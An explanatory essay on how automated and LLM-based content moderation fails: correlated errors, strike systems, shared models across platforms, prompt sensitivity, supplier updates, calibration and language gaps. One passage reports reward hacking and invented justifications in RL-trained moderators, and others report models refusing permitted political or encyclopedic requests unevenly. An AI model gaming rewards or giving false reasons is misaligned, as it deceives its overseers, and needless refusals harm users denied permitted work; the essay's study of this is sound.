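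Discord said a bug in its safety systems wrongly banned around 8,200 accounts from May until the previous week, and 200 more over the weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, gave the figures as about 8,000 and 200. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, says only that the bug "may have led to" the 8,200 bans. Discord says it has reversed all the bans, but a community note on its post disputes this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

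According to Discord, the matching software made an expected kind of mistake, and the reviewers caught it. An engineer who measured the software or the reviewers alone might have found nothing wrong. The fault also affected only about one in 24,000 users, so it would hardly have changed a platform-wide error rate.

The grids probably helped to expose the fault. According to Vishnevskiy, the roughly 8,000 earlier bans involved other harmless images. If those images had little in common, each user would have had little reason to connect their own puzzling ban with anyone else's. The 200 bans at the weekend all involved grids, so users could recognise the pattern in each other's complaints.

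### Accounts suspended on their busiest day

Some rules are based on how an account behaves rather than what it posts. Errors from these rules can cluster at particular moments, because many harmless accounts behave unusually at the same time or for the same reason.

The No Kings coalition organises protests against President Trump. On 17 October 2026, it held its fourth national day of action, meant to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time that day. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, reports that the account stayed offline for about 90 minutes and that the coalition couldn't post again until after 5 p.m.

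Just after 6 p.m., Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the suspension an error and said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency can trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone instead said that Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags on the coalition's behalf. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that the tool was reading at about four times the normal rate in intense bursts, which resembled bot activity. An automated review about an hour later found that the suspension was a mistake.

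The second explanation fits the coalition's objection, since an account can read a lot while posting little. But it came from the spokesman who had been wrong the day before, and only Meta has the logs that could confirm it. The coalition was not satisfied, and said it had also received reports of restricted posts about No Kings and early voting elsewhere on Meta's platforms.

If Meta's explanation is right, the same error could have affected any organisation whose staff used a similar tool in the same way. They would have been most likely to trigger the rule on the day they most wanted to know what people were posting. A fourfold jump in reading may be a much less reliable sign of a bot during a national protest than in an ordinary week.

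Ten days later Meta suspended a page belonging to Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida. Her campaign used the page, Latinos Con Angie, to reach Latino voters, and was posting live from a rally when the page disappeared. According to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026), Instagram's notice cited the rules on "account integrity" and gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal, although the election was a week away.

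The page came back after about an hour. McMorris (2026), in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page*, found that Meta had given no public explanation by 29 October. By 3 November the company had blamed its automated systems, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Live posting from a rally may have triggered a rule much like the one in the No Kings case, but the notice is too vague to confirm it.

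Some of those affected don't believe these were accidents. The 50501 Movement, a protest group, saw the two suspensions together as a sign that Meta had acted deliberately. Legum places the No Kings case in a series of "errors" that affected critics of Trump, including Albanian groups protesting a resort his son-in-law planned, and describes Meta's efforts to get close to the administration.

These cases are good reason to ask for the logs, but they are weak evidence of intent. Legum collected cases in which the victims were critics of Trump, so his list can't show whether Trump's supporters suffer fewer such errors. A rule against sudden bursts of activity would also affect campaigners of every party without anyone at Meta intending it. In Brazil, where a dispute over restrictions on President Lula's accounts reached the electoral court, his opponent's campaign also complained of unfair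 treatment.

Whatever the cause, a count of wrongly restricted accounts understates the harm here, because each suspension counts the same as that of an account with twelve followers. The Oversight Board's co-chairs said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error.

### How repeated errors become account bans

Strike systems treat repeated removals as evidence against a user, because one removal might be a mistake but seven probably aren't all mistakes. This reasoning is sound if the errors are independent. If one fault caused all seven removals, the seventh adds almost no new evidence.

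If a million people each post 200 permitted pictures in a year, and the platform wrongly removes 0.5% of such pictures and issues a strike for every removal, users will get an average of one undeserved strike each. If the errors are independent, only about 77 of the million will get seven or more, enough for Facebook's one-day ban on creating content.

Now suppose that the model always misclassifies one kind of picture but makes no other mistakes, and that 0.5% of users post only that kind. The average error rate is the same, but all 5,000 of those users will reach seven strikes within their first seven posts. They might be tattoo artists or breast-feeding counsellors, but their records will look like those of the platform's worst offenders.

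The Oversight Board has warned that speed makes this worse. If a system checks a user's old photographs while she is asleep, she can't object to the first removal before others follow. A platform can reduce the risk by treating removals with the same cause as a single strike, or by waiting until the user has seen the first notice before counting another. Both measures would also let some real offenders break the rules more times before losing their accounts.

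The Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, about a user who had threatened a journalist, describes two systems Meta uses to disable accounts. One is based on strikes, and the other is a "one and done" approach for violations that Meta classes as egregious. Under the second, a single false match is enough for a user to lose their account. The Board agreed with the ban but found the distinction between "severe" and "egregious" violations unclear and often contradictory.

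An appeal protects the user only if it doesn't repeat the original mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban by Meta is often through more AI. Suppose a model wrongly bans 1% of a group of users, and a second, independent check would make the same mistake 1% of the time. Only one user in 10,000 would be wrongly banned and also lose the appeal. If the appeal goes back to the same model with the same information, nearly all of the wrongly banned 1% will lose it.

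### The same model on several platforms

Someone banned from one platform can usually go to another, but this depends on the platforms making different mistakes. If five platforms each wrongly exclude one person in a thousand, and do so independently, the chance of being excluded from all five is one in a thousand trillion, so in practice it happens to nobody. If all five rely on the same model and the same information, one person in a thousand is excluded from all of them. Each platform's error rate is the same in both cases, so none would find the problem by examining its own figures.

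Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled its effect on hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms choose in turn from the same applicants. Each can rank them with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either staff. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. If one relies on its staff, its ranking contains different mistakes, and the two firms together may hire better people. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the overall quality of hiring can fall when both firms use the more accurate algorithm, even though each has good reason to adopt it.

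That theorem doesn't transfer directly to moderation, because firms compete for a limited number of applicants, whereas one platform can keep a user without taking anything from another. The incentive does carry over. Each platform may sensibly buy the most accurate tool on the market, and no single platform is accountable for a user whom they all exclude.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome homogenization as the extent to which particular individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The paper measures this by dividing the observed rate at which all decision-makers fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. If two platforms each wrongly reject 1% of users, and their errors are independent, both would reject the same 0.01% of users. An observed rate of 0.5% would give a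 ratio of 50.

In experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended heavily on how the model was adapted. So two platforms that give the same language model different written policies won't necessarily ban the same people. They would have to measure how similar their mistakes are.

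Meta and other companies share hashes of terrorist material through a database run by an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). If one member added a harmless image, the others could find and act on copies of it without reviewing it themselves. This does not seem to have happened with the Colombian cartoon. The digital rights group CDT (2022) thought the bank containing the cartoon was probably Meta's own, though it could not tell whether Meta keeps its own hashes separate from GIFCT's.

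Sharing also has large benefits, particularly for small platforms that could not build such a database themselves. It spreads correct entries as well as wrong ones, which can help stop a person who distributes images of child abuse on one platform from starting again on another. The case for sharing is weaker for political violence, where a news report and a piece of propaganda may use the same footage.

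### Shared instructions and central repairs

Human reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes, because they learn the same rules from the same trainers, often in the same office. If their instructions wrongly describe a slogan as a threat, thousands of careful reviewers will remove posts that use it. Replacing them with one model may therefore increase the correlation between errors less than it would if the reviewers were independent.

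The objection is right about shared instructions, which can lead every reviewer to the same mistake. It is less convincing about slips of judgement, such as overlooking a caption or missing a joke, because one tired reviewer's slip doesn't make his colleagues slip too. The Colombian appeals suggest how much this matters. The reviewers presumably worked from common rules, yet they overturned the bank's removals in 210 of 215 appeals, whereas running the matching software again would have removed every copy a second time.

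What Meta gains from switching to language models also depends on how correlated its human reviewers' errors already were. Wallace repeats the company's claim that the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. For the million decisions above, 13% fewer errors would lower the average from 1,000 to 870. If the reviewers' errors were independent and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.001, a bad day (two standard deviations above average) would go from about 1,060 errors to about 2,700. If the reviewers' errors were already just as correlated, the models would make fewer errors on bad days as well as on average. Meta's 13% figure is an average, so it isn't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

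A second and stronger argument for central systems is that a company can repair them in one step. Once Discord had found its bug, it could fix the code and unban the affected accounts together. Meta can move an image from a bank to an "ignore" bank, which prevents the same false match in future. To correct a misunderstanding among thousands of reviewers, a company has to find out who shares it and retrain them, and the lesson may not last. Scattered errors are also harder to find afterwards, since no common record connects them.

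But the repair can't start until someone notices the fault. If Discord's 8,200 bans were spread evenly over the nine weeks from the start of May, the bug banned about 130 accounts a day, and a fix on the third day would have limited the damage to about 400 bans. The advantage of a central system therefore depends heavily on how quickly its operator detects a fault. It also depends on whether the harm is reversible. Discord could give people back their accounts, and Meta could restore a cartoon that hardly anyone had seen, but the No Kings coalition and Nixon's campaign couldn't get back the hours they lost during an event.

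## Why similar posts receive different decisions

Classifiers and LLM moderators are less consistent than match banks, which treat every copy of an image alike. Both can give opposite results for two posts that mean the same thing, and an LLM moderator can give the same post different results on different runs. A decision is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant to the rule, such as a comma in the model's instructions or the order of its training examples.

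An arbitrary decision can still be correct. If a moderator tossed a coin to decide whether to remove an obvious death threat, and the coin came up for removal, the decision would be right even though the moderator had no good reason for it. Errors are not always arbitrary either, since a classifier that mistakes every picture of onions for nudity is consistently wrong.

People can also disagree about a vague rule without being arbitrary. If a rule bans "demeaning" posts, two careful reviewers may differ over a joke about a politician's weight, and each can give a relevant reason. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) uses a dataset of possibly offensive texts in which annotators were unanimous on only 42% of the texts. Software struggles with such cases too. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disputed decisions on Reddit, identifies subtle trolling as a blind spot for language models. Clearer rules would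 reduce this kind of disagreement, but software could still reach different decisions on two posts that differ only by a comma.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose two classifiers judge the same 1,000 posts and each gets 900 right. They agree on every post if they make the same 100 mistakes, but disagree on 200 if none of their mistakes overlap. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when models perform equally well on average but give conflicting results for individual posts. When a company chooses between two such models, it also decides, usually without knowing it, which users will be affected by mistakes.

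In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this inconsistency comes from chance alone. They trained 40 versions of an open model for detecting toxic text on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than a published reference model, then ran the other 35 on four collections of toxic and harmless statements. They repeated the experiment with a second model.

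| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions kept | 35 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Statements on which at least two versions disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The 34.2% depends on how many versions the researchers trained, because a statement counts if even one of the 35 versions disagrees with the rest. The 8.3% is more useful to a user because it is the chance that a different seed would have reversed the decision on a randomly chosen statement. When versions disagreed about a statement, the split was typically about 14% to 86%.

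Gomez and colleagues compare the models to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. They argue that this violates freedom of expression and fair procedure even when the ruling is right, because a restriction on speech should follow from a rule. The principle is sound, but an 86-to-14 split is much less random than a coin flip. The statements were also unusually hard to classify. The reference model was 83% accurate on the collection it was built for and only 58% to 68% on the other three. Ordinary traffic, which includes harmless posts such as birthday greetings, would probably produce much less disagreement.

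The versions also disagreed about some statements that human annotators had judged unanimously, so hard cases don't explain all of the disagreement. The versions disagreed more often about anti-LGBTQ statements than about misogynistic or misandrist ones, which means chance affected some groups more than others.

A classifier's decision on a post can depend on the random seed used to train it. Once deployed, the model makes the same decision on every identical post, but a user who words the same thought slightly differently may get the opposite decision. Retraining the model with a new seed can also change the decision. A majority vote among several versions trained with different seeds would make the result depend less on any one seed, but the company would have to run them all.

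### How a policy becomes a prompt

An LLM moderator can start to treat similar posts differently after a change in its instructions, without any retraining. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how these systems differ from older classifiers. A classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, so the other annotators' labels mostly outweigh one annotator's misreading. An LLM moderator instead works from a prompt that combines an instruction, the policy and the post. With no other labels to outweigh it, a single badly chosen phrase in the prompt can affect every decision.

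The researchers, who work at Spotify, tested this on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several styles and ran each style five times. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least accurate. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had nearly the same accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but labelled some of the same requests differently. Since each was wrong on about 21% of requests, they could have disagreed on anywhere from almost none to about 42% of them. An engineer who compared only their accuracy would not have seen this disagreement.

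Changing the file format, for instance from plain text to XML, changed accuracy. Adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average but affected each category differently, so an example that helps with hate speech may do little for self-harm. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites earlier work in which the order of the examples affected the results. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that telling a model to adopt a personality type changed which texts it labelled hateful.

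Sampling adds variation even when the prompt stays the same. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At zero it takes the most probable word, and at higher settings it picks at random, weighted by the probabilities after temperature has adjusted them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering "violation" and a 40% chance of answering "allowed". Two users who upload the same post will get the same decision 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

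In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found much more stability. They labelled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public, and gave several models Bluesky's policy at four levels of detail. Between 95% and 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same across the levels. On the hardest group of posts, two of the models also agreed well with each other, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

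This is good evidence that modern models don't change their decisions wildly with every edit. But the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the sampling variation. Also, only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts broke the rules, so if 4% of decisions changed there, the changes would outnumber the violations. Some of the changes were improvements, though, and a decision that changes because the prompt now contains a relevant exception isn't arbitrary. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and brought two of the models closer to the human rate.

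A model can also fail to respond when the wording should matter. Chance and Chang tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. No system reliably matched the judgements of annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. When the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions did. Most of the systems were several generations old by then, so newer ones may respond better. (Whether a model applies each criterion in a policy separately is a further question, which *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests.)

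### When the supplier updates the model

A platform that rents its model from another company can start getting different decisions without changing its prompt, because the supplier may have changed the model. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues looked for such changes in the summer of 2025. At regular intervals they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and counted the refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that flags harmful text.

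Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but rates for individual topics changed sharply. Without any announcement from OpenAI, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September, and GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September.

Dai and colleagues ran some of the pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times, because sampling alone could produce a jump like this. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. A single run of a borderline page is therefore weak evidence of a policy, and the refusal rate for a topic with only about ten pages can change a lot by chance. After the repeats, the researchers concluded that refusals about abortion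 had probably increased.

Most of this study concerns what a chatbot will recite, not how it judges a user's post. GPT-4.1 cited the text's length as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, but more than 380 times it repeated a page longer than one it had refused as too long. The moderation endpoint, the closest thing in the study to a platform's classifier, stayed constant between published updates. The results therefore show that a supplier can change a model's behaviour on one subject without notice, but not that this often happens to tools sold for moderation.

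DeepSeek was the most consistent of the chatbots. It varied between refusing and repeating the same page for only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. It also refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China. A user could have predicted those refusals fairly well, but that would not have made them fairer.

When a moderation decision changes, it can be hard to tell who caused the change, because the policy writer, the engineer who wrote the prompt and the model's supplier may each have contributed. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every prompt edit and the reason for it. A platform would also need to record the model's version, since it could otherwise mistake a prompt edit and a model update in the same week for a single change.

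### Confidence scores that bunch at the extremes

Operators control classifiers partly by moving a threshold, which works only if the scores separate doubtful posts from clear ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that the scores of LLM moderators often fail to do this. The Meta researchers trained fairly small models on three of the company's moderation tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. Each attempt consisted of some reasoning followed by a label.

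When the reward depended mainly on the label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and became almost empty. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the designers intended. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but only because the shorter explanations made fewer factual claims. Models first trained on worked examples kept their reasoning well organized, but they justified the label with plausible, made-up reasons that the policy didn't support. The researchers got better results by also rewarding reasoning that was a suitable length and satisfied a written checklist.

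A model that reasons before it labels a post has usually reached a conclusion by the time it produces the label, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose that 95 of every 100 flagged posts score above 0.99. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 would then change almost nothing. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 might halve the removals, but the differences between scores in that narrow band may have little to do with which removals are wrong. An order to require much higher confidence, like the one Zuckerberg gave in 2025, would therefore achieve little with such a model.

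On one of the tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the model could catch only 5% of violations when they required 90% precision. They then had the model give a first decision, check particular facts (such as whether the post contained a link) and decide again. At the same precision, it caught 59%. The model had apparently been able to tell violations from other posts, but its original scores didn't reflect this.

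Another remedy is to run the model several times and average the results. In the formula below, r stands for one possible line of reasoning:

P(violation | post) = sum over all r of P(r | post) × P(violation | r, post)

If four runs on the same post give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the average is about 0.75, a sensible score for a doubtful post. A single run would have given a near-certain score, with a one-in-four chance that it pointed to the opposite decision. On another of Meta's tasks, averaging raised recall at 90% precision by three to five percentage points, with little further gain after about four runs. Averaging takes several times as much computing for every post.

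### What models will write about governments

Training may also teach a model associations that no written policy contains. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared how ten models from six companies treat criticism of governments in ten jurisdictions. Five of these, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and five, including Chile and the United Kingdom, don't. In March 2026 the Board sent each model seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each jurisdiction. It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

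| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Protest flyers and satirical poems | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no political opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or arguments endorsing violence | 94% | 92% |

Models refused some requests based on rules they didn't apply evenly. One of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, in one case on the grounds that it couldn't criticise him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. The requests came from an address in Australia, which weakens the case for treating the leaders differently to protect users from arrest.

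This study tests what models will write, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation. A model that refuses to write an insult to the Thai king might still correctly classify a user's insult as permitted. If a platform used the same model as a moderator, its removals might show the same associations, but the Board didn't test this. The Board also couldn't establish the cause, which might be the training data, later adjustments or deliberate restrictions. The laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan, one of the permissive places, had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and poems.

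### Fixed rules and flexible standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not exceed 50 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. The author of a rule makes most of the choices in advance, whereas a standard leaves them to whoever applies it. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are turning rules into standards. Facebook's hate speech policy moved over the years from broad standards towards detailed rules, at least until 2025. An LLM moderator that enforces such a policy responds to the context of each post, and so in effect applies a vast number of tiny unwritten rules, which the paper calls "rules by the millions".

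On this view, a user reads a policy that looks like a fixed rule, such as a speed limit, but the platform enforces it by judging what is reasonable, so she can't tell how close to the limit she may go. A model also now sets that limit, instead of the people who wrote the policy. A judge who applies a standard normally has to explain how she weighed the competing interests, but nobody can read the model's millions of rules to see how it weighed them.

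Keydar and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how far enforcement departs from the text. The Bluesky experiment provides some evidence. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to quote the parts of the policy behind their decisions, neither cited about 40% of its 177 rules. But many of those rules may not have applied to the posts, and a quotation doesn't prove what produced a decision. When the two models disagreed, they tended to cite different passages, such as the definition of rudeness and an exception to it. Two human lawyers might do the same, so part of what looks like arbitrariness in LLM moderators may be ordinary disagreement about a vague text.

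There is also a good case for flexibility. Fixed rules go out of date, and they catch things they were never meant to ban. A ban on nipples, for example, can remove a picture about breast cancer. Majumdar counts more than 26,000 words in Meta's policies, which is a lot for a reviewer to apply in a few seconds. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) points out that language models have trained on a far wider range of expression than older classifiers, which should help with irony and idiom. It adds that a platform can adapt them to a new policy without labelling thousands of new examples.

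The Bluesky results partly support this. In a random sample of posts, the best model caught 67% of violations, while Bluesky's own system caught 12%. However, 45% of the model's flags were wrong, compared with none of Bluesky's. Detailed rules also improved every model's performance, so the models' greater skill with context didn't come from letting them judge posts without such rules. Giving the models past decisions as examples worked about as well as giving them the written policy, but cost roughly three times as much with the leading commercial models.

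*Content Moderation by LLM* argues more radically that accuracy is the wrong goal for hard cases. If people from different cultures reasonably disagree about a post, there may be no correct answer. The platform then needs legitimacy, meaning that users have good reason to accept its authority even when a decision goes against them. Legitimacy requires accurate, fast and transparent decisions in easy cases, and a reasoned justification and a chance for users to take part in hard ones. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) similarly argues that moderation depends on deliberation, appeals and a community's interpretation of its own values, which a policy in a prompt can't provide alone.

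The evidence is discouraging for the article's prediction that language models will help by writing good explanations. Meta's models gave reasons that the policy didn't support, the definitions of reclaimed slurs changed the explanations more than the decisions, and the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour. A user given a fluent but false reason may be worse off than one given no reason, because she will argue against the wrong thing.

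Its other main suggestion, that models should sort hard cases from easy ones and pass the hard ones to people, looks more promising. But sorting requires a usable measure of the model's uncertainty, and bunched scores don't provide one. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) found that asking models to reason step by step raised their confidence without making it a better guide to whether they were right. On text, a second model trained to predict the moderating model's mistakes did so better than the moderating model's own scores. Results were mixed on posts that combined text and images, where the second model did worse on one of the measures for some moderating models.

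## How changes in language, events and user behaviour alter results

A moderation system can start making different mistakes even if its model, prompt and threshold stay the same, because the posts change. Distribution shift is a difference between the content a system was built or tested on and the content it processes in use.

If x is a post and y is the correct decision on it, we can describe the content on a platform by P(x), how common each kind of post is, and P(y | x), how likely a post of that kind is to break the rules.

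P(x) changes when the mix of content changes. In a quiet month, most videos of injured people might come from users who enjoy posting gore. During a war, many more come from witnesses who want to document what happened, as the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision notes.

When the meaning of an expression changes, the probability of a label given the text, P(y | x), changes even though the text stays the same. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* how users write the juice box emoji as code for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A classifier trained on older posts would have learned only that the emoji stands for a drink.

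When an operator changes a moderation rule, it redefines the label that its classifier is meant to predict. On 29 November 2023, Meta reworded its rule on images of violent death to make clear that it covers the aftermath as well as the moment of death. Labels that reviewers assigned under the old wording could then be out of date.

These changes need different fixes. A new mix of content may only require a new threshold, while a new meaning requires fresh labels from people who know it, and a new rule may require relabelling old examples. Detecting drift won't necessarily show which fix is needed, and in a crisis the operator may need all of them within days.

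### The Gaza threshold change

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 killed an estimated 1,200 people, and about 240 were taken hostage. By mid-December, Israel's military campaign in Gaza had killed more than 18,000 people. As graphic posts surged, Meta lowered its thresholds for removing graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in content from Israel and Gaza, in every language. It accepted more wrong removals in order to miss fewer violations while it was short of human reviewers.

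Meta also used match banks to remove copies of videos that its specialist teams had found to break the rules. It did not apply the usual strikes for these removals, because doing so could have locked many people out of their accounts.

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted footage from Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City, apparently filmed soon after a strike on or near the hospital. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video under the company's graphic content policy, which bans videos of visible internal organs outside medical settings. The software then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had given the violation "a high confidence level". No human reviewed the video at either stage.

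After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta concluded that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs. Meta said that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. Meta restored the post with a warning screen. The Board approved of the screen but objected to Meta also excluding the video from recommendations to adults.

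The lower thresholds may not have caused this removal, because the classifier's confidence was high and the video might have exceeded the normal threshold too. The Board also identified a fault that no threshold would have fixed. The policy's introduction allowed graphic content that raises awareness, but the specific rule on internal organs provided only for removal. Meta's software apparently couldn't apply a warning screen based on context, and it was unclear whether it could send such a post to a reviewer.

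The criticism of Meta's timing is stronger. Meta chose its settings in October, just after an attack whose perpetrators had used social media to broadcast their atrocities. The Board pointed out that the November video posed no such problem and came from a territory where journalists had limited access. Yet by 11 December, more than nine weeks after the attack, Meta still hadn't restored the old thresholds, even though the emergency settings no longer fit the circumstances.

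The Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions. It also reviewed a video of hostages taken from Israel, which Meta had likewise removed and then restored, so the mistakes affected both sides. In its 2024 paper on automation, the Board described the removal of permitted content under the lower thresholds as "drastic", but it didn't give the number of wrong removals or of extra violations caught. Outsiders need both numbers to judge whether lowering the thresholds was worthwhile.

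### Languages with few examples

A system built mainly on English faces a distribution shift whenever someone posts in another language. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) has studied this in several regions. For its report on North Africa, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed moderators, company staff and digital rights advocates, and surveyed 111 users in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

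More than 100 million people speak the Maghrebi dialects, but researchers call them "low-resource" because there is little high-quality text to train on. The word *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria but a pumpkin in Tunisia. People mix Arabic and French in one sentence, or write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, so a word can have many spellings. Elswah found that companies recruit non-native speakers to label training data and give moderators posts from any Arab country, so the classifier and the human who checks it can both misread the same post.

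About 40% of the users surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted their content. This small survey shows what people have experienced and suspect, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Kiswahili words can differ in meaning between countries. Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants* quotes CDT's finding that *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more likely means "gay" in Kenya. A classifier that treats the word the same way in both countries will make mistakes in at least one. TikTok tries to take local culture into account but relies mainly on Kenyan moderators, according to KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms*. JamiiForums, a much smaller platform, employs native moderators from each country.

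*Think Outside the Data* (2025) found that standard ways of preparing text, designed mainly for English, fail on Tamil, Swahili, Arabic and Quechua, which pack more grammar into each word. In Swahili, for example, *nitakupiga* means "I will hit you", while *nitakupigia simu* means "I will phone you". Software that trims words to their stems, a common technique for English, can erase the difference between the two verbs.

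Translating posts into English doesn't reliably help reviewers judge them. According to a leaked document, Facebook used Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could judge borderline posts. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath compared how 88 Mandarin speakers judged four Mandarin phrases from that document with how 175 English speakers judged the translations. One phrase meaning "go die" had become "Monkey". The Mandarin speakers were more likely to see a violation in three of the phrases and less likely in the fourth. Four phrases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the results show that translation can hide a violation or create an apparent one.

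#### The 77% figure

The widely quoted 77% figure for wrongly deleted Arabic content comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US authorities. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021) dates the documents to late 2020.

Later accounts differ on whether algorithms or human moderators made the mistakes. EFF attributes them to algorithms, as do Lien and Vishwanath, who cite a magazine article for the number. The Associated Press attributed them to human moderators. Its longer report, published in Dawn as *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021), describes mostly Moroccan staff who struggled with about 30 dialects. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don’t match demographic realities* also attributes the mistakes to moderators, citing Politico. The Associated Press did not give the sample size or the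 total used to calculate the percentage.

The 77% figure is more likely to be the share of mistakes among flagged posts, perhaps in a single sample or office, than the share of all non-violent Arabic posts that Facebook deleted. The second reading is very unlikely because deleting that many posts would have left hardly any Arabic on the site. Since the figure's original meaning is unsettled, it shouldn't be used as an error rate for Arabic moderation software in 2020, let alone for LLM moderators in 2026.

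Dawn reported that Facebook's documents recorded errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that were appealed. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab annotators to judge 448 deleted Arabic posts. The results suggest that more than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025). Neither sample represents all Arabic posts or measures missed violations.

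In Afghanistan, missed violations were the larger problem, judging by the leaked figure of about 0.2% for hate speech. Dawn reports that Facebook had no list of slurs in Dari or Pashto, and that its menus for reporting hate speech were only in English for Afghan users. This made it hard for them to submit reports that might have improved the company's filters.

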